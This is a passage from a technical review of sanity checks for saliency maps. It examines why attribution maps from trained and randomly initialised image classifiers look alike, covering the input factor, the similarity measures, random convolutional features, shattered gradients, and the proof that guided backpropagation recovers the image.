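The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues gives $(x - x') \odot w/2$ instead, because its integral contains $w\alpha$ where it should contain $w$, and the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is ½. The chain rule produces this extra $\alpha$ if one differentiates $f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ with respect to $x$, but the definition calls for the gradient of $f$ with respect to its own input, evaluated at the point on the path. The halved scores violate completeness because they add up to only half the change in the output. The error does not affect the experiments, since halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged.

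If the weights $w$ of a linear model are random, its gradient map is white noise, but its integrated gradients are a noisy copy of the image. Two such copies will resemble each other for the reasons above. Neither the lower-layer premise nor the architecture premise can explain this resemblance, because a linear model has no lower layers and no convolution.

The result also holds for some deep networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number and leaves the same ReLUs active. So the gradient is constant along the line from a black image to the input, and integrated gradients equal gradient times input.

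### The same similarity without convolution

The multilayer perceptron is a more realistic case. Adebayo and colleagues describe one for MNIST with fully connected layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units below its ten outputs. Once trained, it classifies 98.7 per cent of the test digits correctly. Its structure does not favour local patterns such as edges. At random initialisation, every pixel gets its weights from the same distribution, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change how likely the network is to produce any given output.

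For integrated gradients, the black pixels explain why Adebayo and colleagues still saw similar results in both MNIST networks, since the formula for shared zeros applies to every architecture. The input can therefore produce the similarity that the conjecture attributes to the architecture, at least for this method and dataset.

This does not prove that convolution contributes nothing, because MNIST is a poor dataset for detecting an effect of the architecture on methods that multiply by the input. Its black pixels already push the unsigned correlation to about 0.98, which leaves almost no room for an architecture to raise it further.

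### Integrated gradients without the input factor

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the input's effect on an Inception network's maps by dropping the factor $(x - x')$ and keeping only the averaged gradient. They ran the cascade ten times for each layer. Without the input factor, the maps looked random from the third layer on, while the ordinary maps kept the structure of the image. The SSIM scores without the factor were almost half of those with it.

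So the multiplication accounts for roughly half of the similarity measured by SSIM. The other half could come from the network, though SSIM can also be high where both maps are nearly blank. Rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions once the last layer was random, so by that measure there was little similarity to explain. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compare this with the signed result of 2018.

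Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested the language model BERT, which they had trained further to classify sentences as positive or negative. After randomisation, the maps were dissimilar to the originals with or without the input factor. They say this is because each word enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers with no visual structure, and because they summed the scores over each word's embedding, so positive and negative scores cancelled.

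This fits the idea that the similarity between image maps comes from the input image. However, they compared text maps by cosine similarity, which goes to zero when the signs become random, and image maps mainly by SSIM. Rank correlation, which they computed for both, was close to zero for images too. Some of the difference between text and images may therefore come from the measures.

### When both maps should show the same object

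Trained and random networks can also yield similar maps because the image contains only one thing to highlight. An MNIST image, for example, shows a single digit on an empty background. A correct map of a trained network would mark the digit, and a random network that represents the image reasonably well might yield the same map. In that case, the similarity would not be a fault in the explanation method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this argument and suggests that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since its photographs often show one centred object that matches the label.

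They express the argument as a causal graph. The task $T$ influences both the trained network and the image $X$ on which the test takes place, and the network and the image together determine the map $S$. They call this confounding and propose to average the effect of the network over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test is the special case with only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

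"Confounding" is perhaps too strong a word, because the test compares two networks on the same image, which prevents the task from affecting the map through the image. Averaging over tasks still makes sense, because how much the map changes when random weights replace trained ones depends on the task the network was trained on, and a single task may be unrepresentative.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network has to treat the image differently from an untrained one:

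- **Half digits.** They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
- **Paired photographs.** They put two small ImageNet pictures together in random positions. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

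They compared the gradient with guided backpropagation. The 2018 tests had given different results for the two methods, but both passed the new tests. In the half-digit task, the guided backpropagation maps of whole digits clearly differed between the trained and the random network. When shapes were added, the maps of each trained network marked the object that mattered for its task. In a pair of pictures showing an espresso and a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps marked only the espresso. The maps of a random network marked both pictures, as did those of a ResNet-18 with ordinary ImageNet training but no fine-tuning on the pairs.

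That last comparison shows that the difference comes from learning this particular task, not from training in general. But the reader has to judge the example maps by eye, without similarity scores, and they cover only two methods. Integrated gradients would probably still look insensitive on the MNIST tasks by unsigned rank correlation, because the black background would score zero in every network, even if the trained network's map marked only the digit and the random network's map marked both objects.

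These results weaken the 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation. The claim that its maps do not change was already doubtful because of the bug, and the method passed the test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. But Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with a completely random one and never randomised the upper layers alone. Their results therefore do not affect the finding by Sixt and colleagues that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the last layer. The maps could still change if the lower and middle layers had learned to respond to espresso and not to baboons.

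Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a network with a map that is independent of it. They object that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they examine pass once the task is suitable. The conjecture's similarity premise therefore can't be a fact about explanation methods alone, because the same method can satisfy it on one task and violate it on another.

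### Making the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove traces of the input image from the saliency map. They had noticed that when a trained MNIST network received a picture of a 3, the 3 was visible in the gradient-times-input map for every class, including 5 and 7, so its presence couldn't explain why the network chose one class over another.

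Their remedy is to compute each pixel's score for every class and compare the scores. The map for the chosen class keeps a pixel's score if it is positive and the highest of any class, or negative and the lowest. Otherwise the score is set to zero. For example, a pixel that scores 0.5 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog" is set to zero in the map for "cat".

This is fair only if scores for different classes are comparable. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for any positive λ, and differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives $x \cdot \nabla f(x) = f(x)$. The scores for each class therefore add up to its logit, so a pixel's score is its share of that logit. VGG-19 has biases, but Gupta and Arora found that the sums still rose roughly in line with the logits.

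In a random network, each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score, so they expect a pixel to go blank with probability 1 − 1/k. Their full rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so about 2/k of the scores should remain, or one in 500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Trained networks lose much less of the map. The logit of the predicted class is often two to four times as large as the others, so its gradient is more strongly correlated with the input. Each class also tends to concentrate its score on relatively few pixels. If every class independently used a fifth of the pixels, any two classes would overlap on only 4 per cent of them.

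The results matched these expectations. When Gupta and Arora randomised any single layer of VGG-19, the competitive map went almost blank, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. Competition also removed much, but not all, of the bird from LRP maps of VGG-16. When they trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels, the ordinary map still showed the digit, but the competitive map did not.

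These results are consistent with both the input explanation and the conjecture, because the competition between classes cancels anything that all the classes share. It cancels a pixel's brightness, which multiplies the pixel's scores for all classes equally and so can't affect which class has the highest score. It would also cancel larger gradients along edges if random lower layers produced them regardless of class.

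Passing the test also shows less than it seems to. A map that goes blank certainly differs from the original, but almost any damage to the weights would make it go blank, because the blankness depends mostly on the number of classes. Binder and colleagues make a similar objection to noisy maps.

### Whether viewers respond to the sign or the outline

If the signed and unsigned measures disagree, it matters which is closer to what people see. Sundararajan and Taly attributed the visual similarity to absolute values and drew maps with positive and negative scores in separate channels. In these maps, parts of an 8 switch from positive to negative as the cascade proceeds. The trained network's map covers whole strokes, while the random networks' maps look disjointed. The sum of the scores also moves towards zero, but this isn't visible in the maps because the drawing program scales every map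 to the same brightness range.

Adebayo and colleagues also drew signed maps but formed a different impression. For networks trained on shuffled labels, they noticed the changes of sign but found the shape of the input still clearly visible. They thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. Neither group tested its impression on other people, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that this needed more work.

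Some displays make the image even more prominent. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) uses the attributions as a soft window over the photograph, so that high-scoring parts show through. The viewer then sees the photograph multiplied by the scores, as would happen even with a plain gradient map.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that maps of very different networks can look alike when the signs of the scores are dropped. But they also found that negative scores often lie beside positive ones, probably on the two sides of an edge, and they recommend hiding the negative scores when these are mostly redundant in this way. This makes the map easier to read but removes the information that best separates a trained network from a random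 one.

They then asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of integrated gradients on photographs of the retina, with two of the five judging each image. On 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines around the important regions to a heat map by about two to one, although the outlines missed features more often. To draw the outlines, the researchers set every remaining nonzero score to 1, so the doctors saw neither the signs nor the sizes of individual scores. The study measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy, and did not include a random network.

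Other experiments suggest that people learn little from these maps beyond the location they highlight. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps of captioned pictures and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

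The direct test would be to show people maps from trained and random networks, both with and without signs, but none of these experiments did so. The nearest evidence comes from one of the 68 user studies reviewed in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024). Its participants evaluated networks with various faults, including re-initialised weights. When the weights were re-initialised, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the network's labels.

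## What convolutional layers compute before training

The input image and the similarity measure explain much of the resemblance between maps from trained and random networks, but they don't settle the premise about architecture, which is that random lower layers work much like trained ones. In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues cited three earlier works on untrained networks to support it, none of which was about attribution maps. Their longer paper added a derivation for a one-layer network, which ties the architecture to the maps more directly.

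### What a random filter responds to

By 2009, two research groups had noticed that convolutional networks with random filters recognised objects almost as well as trained ones. In one case, a linear classifier on top of a single random layer reached 53 per cent accuracy on the image collection Caltech101, and training the filters raised this only to 54.2 per cent. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) set out to explain why in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

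Some convolutional units slide one filter over a patch of the image, square every response and add up the squares. Among all patches whose squared pixel values add up to 1, the one that gives the largest output is a regular wave of light and dark stripes, even when the filter is random.

The reason is that any patch is a sum of waves, and convolution multiplies each wave by a fixed factor without mixing them. With $\hat f(\omega)$ for the filter's factor at frequency ω and $\hat x(\omega)$ for the amount of that wave in the patch, the output is

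$$p(x) = \sum_\omega |\hat f(\omega)|^2\,|\hat x(\omega)|^2$$

The amounts $|\hat x(\omega)|^2$ add up to 1, so the output is largest when all of the patch is at the frequency where the filter's factor is greatest. The same calculation works for a row of pixels. Here are the outputs for two filters, one with arbitrary weights and one that is a simple edge detector:

| Pattern along the row | Filter (1, −2, 0.5) | Filter (1, 0, −1) |
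|---|---|---|
| Even brightness | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wave that repeats every four pixels | 4.25 | 4 |
| Alternating light and dark pixels | 12.25 | 0 |

Moving the stripes sideways does not change the output, so the unit is both frequency selective and translation invariant. Saxe and colleagues argue that these two properties make random features useful. The result is exact if the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch and the unit responds most strongly to a pattern other than uniform brightness. For ordinary convolution, without wrapping, some wave produces an output within $4k^3\|f\|^2/n$ of the maximum, where $k$ is the width of the filter $f$ and $n$ is the width of the patch.

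This supports only part of the architecture premise. The theorem holds for any filter, trained or random, so the architecture ensures that the unit prefers some wave, but the weights determine which one. In the table, the first filter responds most to alternating pixels, while the second does not respond to them at all. A map built on the first filter would tend to pick out fine texture, and one built on the second, broader changes in brightness.

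### How useful random features are

Saxe and colleagues tested whether convolution mattered by comparing networks that apply the same random filters at every position with networks that draw new random filters for each position. Across 11 architectures, the convolutional networks scored 3.8 percentage points higher on greyscale images from the object dataset NORB, and 1.5 points higher on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both kinds of network beat a classifier that used the raw pixels. Sharing filters across positions therefore helped only a little, and most of the benefit over raw pixels must come from the local filters, squaring and pooling that both kinds use.

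Training always improved the accuracy of a given architecture. The best trained network on greyscale CIFAR-10 reached 59.5 per cent, compared with 53.2 per cent for the best random one. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. On the full NORB dataset, a network with 48 random filters reached 95.2 per cent, close to the 96.1 per cent of a trained network with a similar design.

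In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured how useful each layer's output is for classification. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the class from that output without changing the network. In a small convolutional MNIST network that had not yet been trained, the random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. The first ReLU made the biggest difference. This is expected, because a linear probe could carry out a random linear step itself, so it needs a nonlinear step to separate classes that it could not separate before.

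MNIST is an easy dataset, on which even raw pixels give a low error. When Alain and Bengio inserted probes into Inception v3, every probe had an error of 100 per cent on ImageNet at the start of training. But the probes may also have been untrained at that point, so this result doesn't show that random features are useless for photographs.

High classification scores don't establish the architecture premise, because two layers can carry the same information and still lead to different gradient maps. In all of these experiments, a trained classifier sits on top of the random features and can adapt to them. Suppose that a trained layer has two outputs, $a$ and $b$, and that a random layer has the outputs $a + b$ and $a - b$. A linear classifier can do equally well with either pair, because it can compute each pair from the other. But if the next layer passes on only the first output, the gradient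 map shows only the pixels that affect $a$ in the trained case, and the pixels that affect either $a$ or $b$ in the random case.

In the longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from this literature. They wrote that random networks have "non-trivial representations" and that an explanation ignoring the weights might still reveal something about the architecture. They recommended using such an explanation only where knowing the architecture is enough for the task.

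### Fitting an untrained network to one image

The third work that Adebayo and colleagues cited concerns networks that produce images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, restored damaged photographs with a convolutional network that had never seen any other image. The network turns a fixed block of random noise $z$ into a picture $f_\theta(z)$. Its weights θ start at random values, and gradient descent then adjusts them to make the picture match the damaged photograph $x_0$, by reducing

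$$\|f_\theta(z) - x_0\|^2$$

The network has two million weights and can eventually reproduce almost any image, including any damage in it. But it fits a natural photograph much faster than it fits noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. Stopping training early therefore reproduces most of the photograph and little of the noise.

Ulyanov and colleagues measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which rises as a picture gets closer to the undamaged original. On nine noisy colour images, their method scored 29.22 after 1,800 steps, and 31.00 with averaging over the last steps and over two runs. A standard hand-designed denoising method scored 31.42. In another test, the network enlarged small images to four times their size and scored 29.90, compared with 28.43 for bicubic interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on a large dataset.

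The network uses no training data, but its weights are no longer random by the time it produces a good picture. The experiment therefore shows which images a convolutional network learns quickly, and provides little evidence about what its random filters compute at the start. The network is also a generator, whereas attribution maps explain classifiers. The generator's design matters too, since Ulyanov and colleagues found that adding skip connections to one of their networks made it much worse at filling in missing regions.

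Later work suggests that the deep image prior is weak evidence about edges in particular. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits low frequencies first, so stopping early acts as a low-pass filter, which blurs a picture because sharp edges depend on high frequencies. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports that natural images are also easier to fit than noise for a much simpler generator, whose trainable filters are only one pixel wide. So the preference for natural images doesn't require the network to learn any spatial filters, let alone edge detectors.

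### Recent comparisons of random and trained features

More recent work has compared random features directly with trained ones, often using the brain as a reference. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. For every pair of pictures, it measured how differently a network layer responded to the two. It did the same for V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.053 for the first layer of an untrained network and 0.022 for that of a conventionally trained one. However, using only each picture's overall brightness gave a correlation of 0.054.

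Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, later found that the untrained network's advantage was not robust. It depended largely on whether the analysis removed a pattern of brain activity common to all the pictures. When a regression specified in advance predicted the brain responses from each network's first layer, the trained network did better in both of the study's datasets, including for all eight people in the second. A simple baseline of brightness and local contrast did better than every network under the same regression.

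The baseline matters for the conjecture. If a random first layer resembles V1 mainly because both respond to brightness and contrast, which pass through almost any layer, then the resemblance would come mostly from the input, and the architecture would play only a small part.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that some convolutional networks with random weights match brain data better than pretrained classifiers do. But an evolutionary search had selected their architectures to fit brain data, and that selection is itself a kind of training. The result shows how much an optimised architecture can contribute, which may be far more than an ordinary classifier's architecture does.

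Near the output, random and trained networks have little in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used 50 dimensions per model to describe how 162 vision models group 22,248 pictures of objects, then measured how often each dimension recurred in the other models. Untrained networks scored near the bottom, as did raw pixels and random noise. Among trained models, differences in architecture did not explain which dimensions recurred. The analysis used the layer just before the output, so random and trained networks could still resemble each other, but only in lower layers.

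### The gradient of a one-layer network

The derivation by Adebayo and colleagues starts from a very small network. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\,x_{i+k,\,j+l}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(z_{ij})$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active, meaning that $z_{ij}$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. This is also the slope of the ReLU at that unit. A pixel away from the border, where padding complicates matters, feeds into nine units, and each of them multiplies it by a different weight of the filter. By the chain rule, its gradient is

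$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-l}\,w_{kl}$$

The image affects the gradient only through which of the nine nearby units are active, so for any one filter the map can contain at most 2⁹ = 512 different values away from the border. Where the brightness is even, all nine units receive the same input, so either all of them are active and the gradient is the sum of the weights, or none are and it is zero. Near an edge, some units may be active and others not, which gives the gradient a different value.

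For example, a filter with three weights might slide along a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 that continues with 1s on the left and 3s on the right.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $z$ for filter (1, −2, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
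| $z$ for filter (1, −1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first filter's weights add up to −0.5, so its units are inactive wherever the brightness is even. Only the unit at pixel 3 is active, so the gradient consists of that unit's three weights, placed on pixels 2 to 4. The second filter's weights add up to 0.5, so its units are active almost everywhere. Only the unit at pixel 4 is inactive, which changes the gradient at pixels 3 to 5.

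Both maps change at the step. In absolute values, the first is black with three bright pixels. The second is grey with one bright pixel and one black one, and pixel 3 blends into the background. A person would probably notice the edge in both, even though the maps rank the pixels differently. The architecture and the image determine where a map can change, and the weights determine its values there.

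Some edges don't appear, because with these two filters a rise in brightness changes the gradient only if the brightness more than doubles. If the row went from 1 to 1.5 instead of to 3, the first map would be 0 throughout and the second 0.5 throughout. A filter whose weights sum to zero, such as (−1, 0, 1), can respond to a rise of any size, but random weights almost never sum to exactly zero. A real layer has dozens of filters with different thresholds, so together they would pick up more edges than any one of them.

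This result depends on convolution. If every position had its own random filter, the gradient in an even area would be a sum of unrelated weights that differed at each pixel, and the area would look like noise. Sharing one filter across positions makes the gradient uniform in even areas, so edges stand out. Of the arguments for the architecture premise, this one best explains how convolutional structure could shape an attribution map without training.

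Adebayo and colleagues also made SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation maps for this network, and all of them looked like the output of an edge detector. For integrated gradients, some of this resemblance must come from multiplying the gradients by the image.

### Attribution maps and edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using a fixed formula, with no learned weights and no information about any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with attribution maps from the trained Inception v3 and found some of the maps strikingly similar. The closest by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had also responded least to randomisation.

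In a second comparison, Adebayo and colleagues set everything in an image except its edges to zero and made new maps of the result. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the full image. The researchers concluded that attribution methods mostly use the edges of the image. The bug in their randomisation code should not affect either comparison, since both used the trained network.

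The comparisons show that a convincing map is easy to produce without a classifier. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photograph, and a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird may take the outline as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

The resemblance between explanation maps and edge maps is ambiguous evidence that the architecture alone is responsible. Zeiler and Fergus found that trained lower layers also respond to edges, and an object's outline is often useful for recognising it, so a faithful map of a trained network could also look like an edge map. The resemblance is also strongest for guided backpropagation, which tends to recover the image itself when the weights are random. If the architecture alone made maps look like edges, the plain gradient should show the same effect in deep networks.

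### Why the argument weakens with depth

Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked convolutional layers. One difficulty is that adding layers makes each pixel's gradient depend on a larger patch of the image. In the one-layer network, the gradient depends on nine units, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels. Each further 3 × 3 layer widens the patch by four pixels, so with ten layers it measures 41 × 41, and pooling would make it larger. Few pixels in a photograph have perfectly even surroundings of that size, so the gradient can vary almost everywhere and edges no longer stand out against a uniform background.

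The gradient of a deep random network also varies erratically from one input to the next. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with networks that take a single number as input, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values. The gradient changed gradually across these values in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with no visible relation between the gradients at neighbouring inputs.

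Their explanation comes from counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every unit on it is active. In a random network, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both. With $L$ layers, the correlation is then

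$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

For ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decline because they add paths that no ReLU can block. In a network with skip connections and batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where β scales what each block adds to its input. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1.

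The proofs cover fully connected networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With two layers, the gradients for different images were clearly related, with or without skip connections. With 50 layers, the relation was still visible in the network with skip connections but had disappeared in the one without. Both networks used batch normalisation, which keeps most units active for about half of the inputs. Without it, many units in deep layers are always on or always off, so the gradients should shatter more slowly than the formula predicts.

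These results compare the gradients of different inputs, while an attribution map compares the pixels of one image. The two cases are closely related in a purely convolutional network that sums its last layer, because every pixel's gradient is the same function of the patch around it. Two pixels with different surroundings are therefore rather like two different inputs. Their gradients could plausibly also become unrelated as depth increases, but this extrapolates from what Balduzzi and colleagues measured.

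The HOG scores in *Playing the Network Backward* fit this account. The gradient maps of the trained and the random VGG-16 shared almost no edges, so they can't both have traced the edges of the photograph. The maps for ResNet-50 shared somewhat more, as expected from its skip connections, although its trained batch normalisation values may also have contributed.

Binder and colleagues argue that noise may have made the gradient look misleadingly good in the 2018 tests. Shattering is also a likely source of that noise. Guided backpropagation doesn't compute the true gradient, so the path-counting argument doesn't apply to it, and its maps of random networks look much less like noise.

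## Guided backpropagation recovers the image from random weights

Guided backpropagation is the only method with a proof of why random networks give recognisable maps. In the simplest case, the map approximates the input image regardless of the random weights or the class being explained. The proof grew out of an earlier observation that such maps depend surprisingly little on the neuron they explain.

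### Maps that barely depend on the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, compared the gradient, DeconvNet and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. All three methods run backward from a chosen neuron, such as the logit of one class. The gradient and the hybrid also use information from the image's forward pass about which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window. DeconvNet uses only the max-pooling positions.

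Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the influence of the neuron with that of the record by keeping the record of one photograph fixed and changing the neuron. They used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and made maps for the most active neuron in a layer, a random neuron, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The maps barely differed, particularly near the output. The gradient and the hybrid picked out the main object in a photograph, but it was the same object whichever class neuron they started from.

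The record holds much of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the first network's output, with the record as extra input. With both parts of the record, its error was 46 per cent lower than with the active ReLUs alone, and 15 per cent lower than with the pooling positions alone. They compare the record to the phases in a Fourier transform, which give the positions of the waves in an image but not their strengths. A picture with the correct phases and random strengths still shows the edges.

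However, the record alone was not enough to recover the edges. Of the eight backward rules tried on AlexNet, only those that set negative signals to zero during the backward pass recovered them.

### A random network with one convolutional layer

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why this step matters so much. The gradient passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit was active in the forward pass, a condition they call the forward ReLU. DeconvNet instead requires the signal to be positive in the backward pass, which they call the backward ReLU. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions.

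Their network consists of the image, one convolutional layer with $N$ filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that gives the logits. Each filter has $p$ weights and slides over $J$ overlapping patches of the image, $y_1$ to $y_J$. The logit of class $k$ is

$$S_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter and $v_{ij}$ is the upper weight that connects this filter's output at patch $j$ to class $k$. All the weights are independent random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

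On the way down, the signal $v_{ij}$ reaches the unit for filter $i$ at patch $j$. If the signal meets both conditions, guided backpropagation multiplies it by the filter and adds the result to the pixels of the patch. The map is therefore

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{J} D_j^{\top} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ReLU}(v_{ij})\;\mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\; w_i$$

The matrix $D_j^{\top}$ puts a patch back in its place in the image. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ only sets the scale.

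### Why the image reappears

Consider a single patch $y$ and the filters that are active on it. Any filter is the sum of a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. If the filter is active, the part along the patch must be positive. The part at right angles is as likely to point one way as the other, so it averages out to zero. The active filters therefore add up to a vector in the direction of the patch. If inactive filters count as zero, the average is

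$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\, w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

For example, a patch of two pixels with the values (1, 1) activates only the first two of the filters (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The average of those two filters is (1, 1), which is the patch. The patch (2, 1) activates the same two filters, so the average is still (1, 1), which points in a slightly different direction from the patch. Matching the direction of every patch takes many filters.

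The backward ReLU removes every negative $v_{ij}$, so the upper weights can't cancel the filters out. The average of ReLU($v_{ij}$) is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Because the upper weights are independent of the filters, the average of the product is the product of the averages, $c^2/(2\pi)$ times $y/\|y\|$. A different class has different upper weights, but with many filters their average is about the same, so the choice of class hardly matters.

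Finally, the method puts the patches back and adds them up where they overlap. If the filter moves one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border lies in $p$ patches. If every patch also has the same norm $\|y_j\|$ (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), each of these pixels receives $p$ contributions in proportion to its own value, so the sum is proportional to the image. With enough filters, $E(x) \approx x$ for every class, which is Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues.

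*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats guided backpropagation and the main rules of several other methods, including LRP, as cases of one "negative filtering rule". It reports that masking negative vectors can bring an attribution map closer to the input.

### What happens if the patches differ in brightness

Nie and colleagues assume equal norms in their proof, but in a photograph a patch of sky has a much larger norm than a patch of shadow. Without the assumption, the factor $y/\|y\|$ gives every patch the same strength, however bright it is. The effect is easy to see on the row of pixels from the one-layer example, with patches of three pixels:

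| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the patches $y$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the patches $y/\lVert y\rVert$ | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 2.17 | 1.84 | 1.73 |

The sum of the unscaled patches is a copy of the row. The last line shows the actual average, in which the dark and bright areas have the same value and only the step between them stands out. So the expected map is closer to an edge-enhanced version of the image than to a copy, which may partly explain why guided backpropagation maps look like the output of an edge detector. The map largely keeps the image's colours because the direction of a patch includes the balance between its colour channels.

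### How many filters it takes

The number of filters needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as

$$N \sim \frac{p}{\epsilon^2}$$

For a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, $p$ is 27, so an error of 0.1 gives 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters. Nie and colleagues put the number on the order of 1,000, since the bound leaves out some factors. It is an upper bound, and fewer filters are often enough in practice. The first layer of VGG-16 has only 64, yet its guided maps are clear. One likely reason is that each pixel lies in several patches, whose errors partly cancel.

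The bound depends on the size of the patch, not the size of the image, which is why local connections help. In a fully connected network, each unit's patch is the whole image. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, $p$ is then 150,528, and reaching the same error would take about 15 million hidden units.

Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, the guided map showed the cat clearly. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network and gave it 70,000 hidden units. The map improved but was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

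This last comparison is less decisive than it looks. The shrunken image has 12,288 values, so the fully connected network had almost six units per input value, while the convolutional network had fewer than half as many filters as there are weights in each filter. By the bound alone, the fully connected network should have had the smaller error. The overlap between patches probably offset much of the convolutional network's disadvantage. The convolutional network's map also had about twelve times as many pixels, which makes it easier to see a cat through the noise.

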